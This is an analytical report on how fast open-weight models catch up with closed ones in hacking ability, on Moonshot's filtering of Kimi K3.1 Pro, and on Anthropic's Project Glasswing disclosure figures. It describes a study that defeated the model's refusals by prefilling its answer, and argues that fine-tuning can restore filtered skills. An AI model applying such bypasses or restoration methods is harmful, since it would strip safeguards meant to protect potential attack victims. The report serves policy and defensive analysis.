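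The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The main one was the 32-step corporate network that Mythos Preview had completed six times in ten. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore have been longer than seven months, and the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

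AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. This limits what they show about how dangerous the models are in practice more than what they show about the lag, since the closed models faced the same easy conditions.

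AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and says it has probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the true lag a little shorter. People who download a model can also spend months adapting it.

The open-weight models cost less per solved task, and they were also cheaper to run on the ranges. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

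### A lag measured backwards

AISI's method can measure the lag only for abilities that have already spread. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached the ability of February's closed models, a lag of four months. By then, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, both in April. The GLM-5.2 result doesn't show how long open-weight models would take to replicate those jumps, and AISI says it doesn't predict whether they will. One of the jumps did spread at about the usual speed, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on complete browser exploits in August.

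The best closed models have since improved again. AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted route through the network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a lag of four to seven months held here too, an open-weight model would solve Zero Energy in the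 first half of 2027, though AISI's warning about predicting from past lags applies to this estimate.

Estimates of the lag in general ability have also fallen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used external data and put it at 4 to 8 months. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put it at about 4 months. The methods differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but hacking ability doesn't seem to have spread faster than other abilities.

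### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds figures for the other models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
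|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws turned into a complete exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step break-in | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for milestones on the way to an exploit, such as crashing the browser and then gaining the ability to read and write its memory. K3 could therefore score 32 per cent without completing an exploit. At the last milestone, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine.

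The wide gap in scores is compatible with a lag of a few months, because a model only a few months behind can score much lower when the frontier has just advanced sharply. CAISI did not convert K3's results into a lag in months.

K3 completed the 32-step break-in once in ten attempts, whereas the best closed models completed it six or seven times. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The security firm Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, finding that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

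CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and it estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards. This is the right way to compare underlying ability, but it overstates the advantage an ordinary attacker gets from paying for a closed model, because the public versions have safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, so despite its lower score, it may have been more useful to someone who can't get past the closed models' safeguards.

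### Task, budget and software

How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. In the cases so far, the lag ranges from zero, for recognising a flaw in code that a person has already picked out, to more than seven months, for V4-Pro in a long network attack. Long attacks probably show a longer lag because one failure can end the attempt. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 98 per cent of the time finishes about half its runs, while one that succeeds 93 per cent of the time finishes about one in ten. Two models with similar scores on short tasks can therefore differ widely on long attacks.

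AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money. The $85 that pays for one run with Opus 4.5 would pay for 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs help a model that sometimes succeeds, but not one that always stalls at the same step. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 22 have a 90 per cent chance. On a defended network, though, failed attempts might alert someone before one succeeds. The token limit seems to matter less for short tasks. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million and used a larger set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

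Performance also depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and tracks progress. On a test of software repair in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the best model with only a basic scaffold, according to AISI. New models with a basic scaffold usually did not match the previous generation with a good one. A good scaffold can therefore make up for much of the lag, and anyone can build one around an open-weight model.

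A test by the Israeli firm A Security, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November, also suggests a short lag. The firm ran seven models in its own four-agent system on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent. None of the five closed models found more than 86 per cent per run. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, though these figures leave out parts of the system. But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the flaws were in small applications created for the test. A test in which most models find most of the flaws also can't show much of a gap between them. The result supports a short lag for routine web flaws but is little evidence about browser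 exploits.

### Learning from closed models' answers

Some of the variation may come from open-weight developers' use of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a training set made of its models' answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit development.

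If that is right, the safeguards on closed models block misuse by users and also keep dangerous examples away from imitators, which lengthens the lag in hacking relative to programming in general. A developer that loosened its classifiers would also shorten the hacking lag.

The accusation is unproven, and the evidence for it is indirect. K3 was also weak at mathematics, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats as another possible sign of distillation, but cyber classifiers can't explain that weakness. Moonshot's models had also shown little progress in hacking and mathematics before Fable existed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, improved only modestly on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in those two subjects. Whatever the cause of K3's weakness, Moonshot overcame most of it within three months.

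### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

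Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express. Such filtering is one of the few model-level safeguards that might still work after the weights are published.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, using an internal test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. The table combines Moonshot's own figures as reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ExploitGym is a second exploit benchmark.

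| Model | Internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 33.3% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released (open) | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
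| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 100 | 42.4 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but left most of the new ability in place. The score rose 48 points from K3's level, and would have risen 57 without the cuts, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. The most likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run it, see what went wrong and try again, and Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro extensively on that kind of work.

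Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. All five scores on the internal test match what a set of 21 tasks would produce, with 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 successes. If the test is that small, the filtered and unfiltered versions differ by two tasks, and two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The difference is more reliable if the test is larger or each score combines several runs. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report.

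It is also unclear how much the release added to what attackers could already do. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the internal test from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to below it, so Moonshot avoided raising the best open-weight score there. On ExploitBench, however, K3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.3 by 20 points. Its score of 74.7 is close to the 76 per cent that the leading American models had averaged in July, although the two sets of tests may have used different settings. The open-weight frontier for exploits had probably moved forward, although Moonshot could fairly say that closed models remained ahead.

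Attackers can choose whichever open-weight model suits them best. If one developer holds its model back by ten points, attackers lose the full ten points only if no other developer publishes something better. Because DeepSeek's model was already available, they lost almost nothing on the kind of task Moonshot tested.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on Wednesday 4 November, the deadline it had promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses.

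The model's size limits who can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so ITHome considers it practically impossible to run on a home graphics card. That would stop a hobbyist, but a criminal group could rent a server. Eight of the largest-memory AI chips on sale in 2025 could hold the compressed version, and Toner imagined someone stacking that many chips in a basement.

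Agent Arena, a public ranking built from more than 17,500 real working sessions, has since placed the model first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, which supports Moonshot's claims about its general ability. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested its refusals in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control the text it continues from.

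The refusals therefore give little protection, so most of it has to come from the filtering, which neither test measured. An outside group can test how well the released model hacks, but to measure the filtering's effect it would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not shared.

### Whether filtering lasts

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the best evidence that filtering can survive tampering. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained small language models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after training.

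Refusal training teaches a model to withhold something it knows, and a small amount of further training can undo it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to collect the material and train the model on it.

There are two reasons to doubt that K3.1 Pro has the same resistance. First, Moonshot built it on K3 instead of training it from scratch, and removing data from the later training can't erase what K3 had already learned, which was enough to complete the simulated break-in once. Second, hacking is harder to separate from programming than knowledge about pathogens is from the rest of biology. A model trained without virology lacks facts that it can't easily work out, while a model that programs very well but has seen few exploits lacks practice, which an attacker can supply by training it on tasks with automatic checks for success.

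Developers already know how to add that practice. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a full method for building a cybersecurity model. The laboratory generated its own security data, continued the model's general training on it, and finished with worked examples and reinforcement learning. It didn't test whether this reverses earlier filtering, but its work shows that a skilled team can replace missing security data.

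Training on 300 million tokens is also not a high barrier for a well-funded attacker. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. By the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 300 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 130 hours on one modern AI chip. In practice, the attacker would need many chips at once to hold the model, and people who know how to train it. *Deep Ignorance* discusses whether this much resistance is enough and concludes that the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people the developer doesn't control.

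Filtering is probably most useful for delaying less capable attackers. Someone who can download a model but can't retrain it can use only the filtered version. A state hacking unit can retrain it, but also depends less on AI. The delay lasts only until someone publishes a retrained copy, because a single upload gives everyone the restored ability.

Other Chinese developers have made similar cuts. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. If all the leading developers did this, open-weight models would fall further behind in hacking even if their lag in programming stayed the same. But a single capable developer could break the pattern, and criminals already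 use open-weight models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government was also planning restrictions. On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code or disguises it from detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools that help find software flaws would require a licence. The distinction reflects the dual-use problem, since finding flaws is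 much more valuable to defenders than purpose-built malware is.

Moonshot probably began its cuts before the draft appeared, because a week is too short to filter the data and repeat a large training run. It may have known what was coming, or it may have acted for its own reasons. It was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it of using banned chips.

The draft would also require a licence to export the core technology of very large models, including their weights. A model qualifies if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. No DeepSeek model had passed two trillion by late October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), although DeepSeek V4.1-Flash outscored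 K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own exploit test. A size threshold can therefore cover a model that is weaker at hacking and miss a stronger one, unless the vaguer top-ten rule applies.

The controls would probably do little to stop an open-weight release. Technology already published as open source is exempt, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Later releases would go through a simplified procedure that *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes as "immediate approval upon filing". The government could presumably withhold approval to delay a particular model, but the draft rules favour open release.

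The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposed amendments, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but one part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters of any listed technology must now register with the commerce ministry beforehand. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), distinguishes this from needing a licence. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies have to register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights.

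## Project Glasswing: early access for defenders

Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous capability before releasing its model. Anthropic instead kept the capability in Claude Mythos Preview and, from April 2026, used Project Glasswing to restrict who could use it. Since May, Anthropic has published counts of the resulting findings and fixes, so outsiders can estimate how much repair work came from giving defenders early access.

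### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of what Mythos Preview had found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The projects' maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

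Anthropic chose the examples itself, but they show why it hesitated to sell the model. It said Mythos Preview had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and that models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at this work. A customer with little expertise might therefore be able to carry out attacks that once required a specialist. Anthropic planned to develop filters for dangerous requests on a less capable model first. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

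Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Keeping Mythos Preview entirely private would have prevented its misuse, but it would have left defenders no better prepared when a rival released a similar model.

### Who received it, and on what terms

The launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the security firm CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. They and more than 40 other organisations in the first group could use the model to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

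Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits could pay for drafting fixes as well as finding flaws, but the cash for open-source maintainers was only 4% of the credits' value.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Project Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic let business customers scan code with the newer Mythos 5 but gave them only the results. This prevents a dishonest customer from directing the model through a live attack, but a list of flaws in widely used code would still be valuable to an attacker.

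OpenAI chose wider access from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasts this with the small group given access by Anthropic. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration" and has proposed extending it to allied democracies.

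Wider access reaches more defenders but gives attackers more chances to obtain the model. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting the model reach an attacker. The chance of at least one failure is then about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Tiered access reduces the danger by giving the most capable tools to fewer people, but it leaves most defenders with weaker tools.

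The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three access tiers for security professionals and said Glasswing members would move to one called Specialized Access. The programme includes Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's ordinary commercial models, with fewer blocks on security work.

### From a finding to an installed fix

A model's finding starts as a *candidate*, which may be a crash or only a hypothesis about a flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report. The project's maintainers receive the report privately and decide whether the flaw needs a fix. If they release one, users still have to install it. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send everything at once, so it sends them reports without the outside check.

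The May counts below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November counts come from Anthropic's (2026) progress dashboard. Both sets cover open-source software, and the November counts include findings from Claude models other than Mythos.

| Stage | 22 May | Share of findings | 2 November | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
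| Found | 23,019 | 100% | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 8.3% | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 7.5% | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 6.9% | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 6.3% | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 0.4% | 629 | 1.7% |
| Installed by users | unknown | – | unknown | – |

Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because 1,129 of the reports in May and 3,225 in November went out without a review. As a share of reports rather than findings, fixes rose from 6.1 to 12.4 per cent.

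Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives a lower figure of 75 fixes, which covers only flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 of these to maintainers, who had fixed 14 per cent of them. Comparing the 75 fixes with all 23,019 findings understates the progress.

The number of findings is uncertain, since nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of them. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they examined, but they gave priority to those that looked most serious, so the rest may contain more mistakes. Reviewers also lowered some severity ratings. By May, they had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 1,094 (62 per cent).

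### Where the work piles up

In the little over 23 weeks between the two dates, the total number of findings rose by an average of about 638 a week, reviewed findings by 191, reports to maintainers by 149 and fixes by 23. Reports without a fix increased from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 fixes a week, clearing that backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

The backlog of necessary repairs is smaller, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth acting on. But the rate of fixes doesn't seem to have risen. The dashboard had counted 421 fixes by early September, and fixes averaged a little over 20 a week both before and after then. Some recent reports will lead to fixes later, so the full effect of sending more reports isn't visible yet.

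Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report, but its figures suggest that fixing them is slower still. Reporting is also delayed after checking. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest repeated known flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

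In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which makes the fixes hard to count. And the people making the fixes were already overloaded.

The first reason explained much less by November. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about three-fifths of the 1,596 reports made by that date would still have had no recorded fix more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates that needed no fix of their own, but the 90-day window can't explain the rest.

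The third reason has more support. Volunteers maintain most open-source software, and in March Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described them as already flooded with vague or mistaken AI-written reports. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unfixed.

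Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the open-source rate. The flaws may have been easier to fix, and the count is Anthropic's own. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that the companies controlled the code, had paid staff, and didn't need to coordinate with outside volunteers.

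When GLM-5.3's weights became available in late August, maintainers had fixed about 1.6 per cent of Anthropic's findings in open-source software. The remaining real flaws were still awaiting fixes, so the lag of almost five months was much too short for this repair process. This doesn't mean that attackers could suddenly exploit tens of thousands of flaws, because they would have to find the flaws themselves and many are minor.

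### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is the most persistent critic of the project's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the outcome "a staggering failure", mainly because it counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that is separate from the dashboard's totals. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a code computed from the details. Once it reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic hasn't altered them since. Before then, an entry shows little more than the date, status and estimated severity. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries:

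| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |

The ledger covers 19.4 per cent of all 37,966 findings, and the 217 fixes are 0.57 per cent of that total. Without duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger has 5,276 findings, of which 4.1 per cent are fixed and 92 per cent are with maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the share with maintainers as "almost 13%", but that is the share of all findings, not of the 5,276. It also puts the fixes at less than 0.5 per cent of all findings, slightly below the 0.57 per cent given above.

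The dashboard's count of 629 fixes is nearly three times the ledger's. One likely reason is that Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, often about 45 days after a fix, to give users time to install the fix. A recently fixed flaw might still appear in the ledger as reported rather than fixed. Garrity (2026) noticed a similar mismatch in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. He suspected that Anthropic had generated the ledger partly with AI and not checked it properly.

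VulnCheck's claim that only 15 more fixes arrived between September and November depends on which count is used. The dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period, which is still small compared with almost 12,000 new findings.

The sudden rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, is also less telling than VulnCheck suggests. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a ledger entry marked "duplicate" repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity had warned that if Anthropic held on to findings, other people would discover and fix the same flaws first, and he saw the rise as confirmation. Better evidence for his warning is that, by September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

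VulnCheck also questions how the share of findings confirmed as real could rise to 94.2 per cent while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Anthropic's definition mostly explains this, because it counts duplicates of real flaws as real, along with flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The percentage therefore measures how often the model describes genuine defects, and is a much weaker guide to how many useful new reports maintainers receive.

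Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to answer. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. If a model exaggerates severity, maintainers can't use its ratings to decide which reports to read first.

Each flaw in the public catalogue of known flaws has a CVE identifier. VulnCheck also attributed 442 of this year's 93,450 identifiers, about 0.5 per cent, to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using only two of those flaws. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database. The low number of attacks might mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that fixes arrived before attackers could use them.

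### Sending reports without human review

Because reviewers were in short supply, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to maintainers who sign up, without human review. By then, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, confirmed about 6,000 by hand and sent roughly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

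The November dashboard listed fewer unreviewed reports, 3,225, because Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals. This suggests that around a third of the unreviewed reports had duplicated Anthropic's other findings. Each duplicate would have taken some of a maintainer's time.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes the terms of the scanning service. Each report explains how to reproduce a flaw and sometimes proposes a fix. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the service. Unreviewed reports have no publication deadline. The service is for established projects that already keep up with serious reports and have time to investigate more. It should therefore speed up repairs in projects with spare capacity, but it does little for those that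 asked Anthropic to slow down.

In an early trial, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

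The results were much less impressive for curl, a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed accounts of two rounds of scanning. In the first, which he described in May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), Mythos examined 178,000 lines of code. Maintainers confirmed one of the five reported vulnerabilities, which was of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*.

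Curl later joined OSS Scanner and received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. VulnCheck cited an interim count in which 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine still needed assessment. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdict on all 45:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
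| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. But 41 reports identified a real problem of some kind, so Stenberg considered them high in quality, though "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He had also raised curl's standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so reports were less likely to be confirmed.

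Several factors may explain the gap between 11 per cent for curl and 88 per cent in Anthropic's trial. The trial examined only findings that the model had rated as serious, but the model rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity and the other as medium. Curl is also among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind, so it probably had few serious flaws left. Finally, curl's maintainers applied their own reporting standard rather than the Anthropic standard used by the trial's testers.

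Stenberg's account also shows that even correct reports can create a lot of work. The reports were long, and people had to write most of the fixes, though a few of the proposed ones were almost exactly what was needed. Eleven of the bugs still needed attention when he published. He said curl might reconsider taking part if future findings were equally trivial.

### Repairs that the counts leave out

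Glasswing's results look better when they include partners' work on their own code. The dashboard excludes most of this work because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic discovers. SecurityWeek notes that the May counts cover only open-source projects and that Anthropic did much of the scanning.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet services company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which also tested Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total for all projects after seven months.

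Most partners have not said how many flaws they fixed, so a rate for the whole project can't be calculated, but there are some indirect signs of increased patching. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time".

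These companies pay their own engineers and can send updates directly to customers, which probably explains much of their advantage over volunteer projects. More published fixes mean more work for the people who install them.

Mythos accounts for only part of the extra discovery. The Atlantic Council reports that curl's rate of security reports doubled in a year, and Stenberg thinks other people with capable AI tools would probably have found many of the flaws in his 45 reports. Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026, only six of them from the two Mythos-era scans described above. Maintainers would therefore have faced a heavier workload even without Glasswing, although Anthropic added to it.

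### What a head start requires

Ee, a policy consultant, and Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that defenders will waste their head start unless someone helps them use it. In 2025 they proposed *differential access*, a strategy of shaping who can use AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. This involves both restricting models and actively getting useful tools to defenders. They think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has planned adequately for the latter.

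They compare managed access to a lockdown during an epidemic. China's early Covid restrictions kept infections low for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, many people died. Similarly, the time gained by withholding a model does little good if hospitals and water companies are no less vulnerable when it ends.

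The plan begins with triage, or deciding whom to help first. One approach is to start with cloud providers and security contractors, because a single improvement there can protect many customers. Another is to start with sectors where a successful attack would do the most damage, such as electricity, water and transport. Widely used software and security products also deserve priority, since one flaw in them can expose organisations in every sector.

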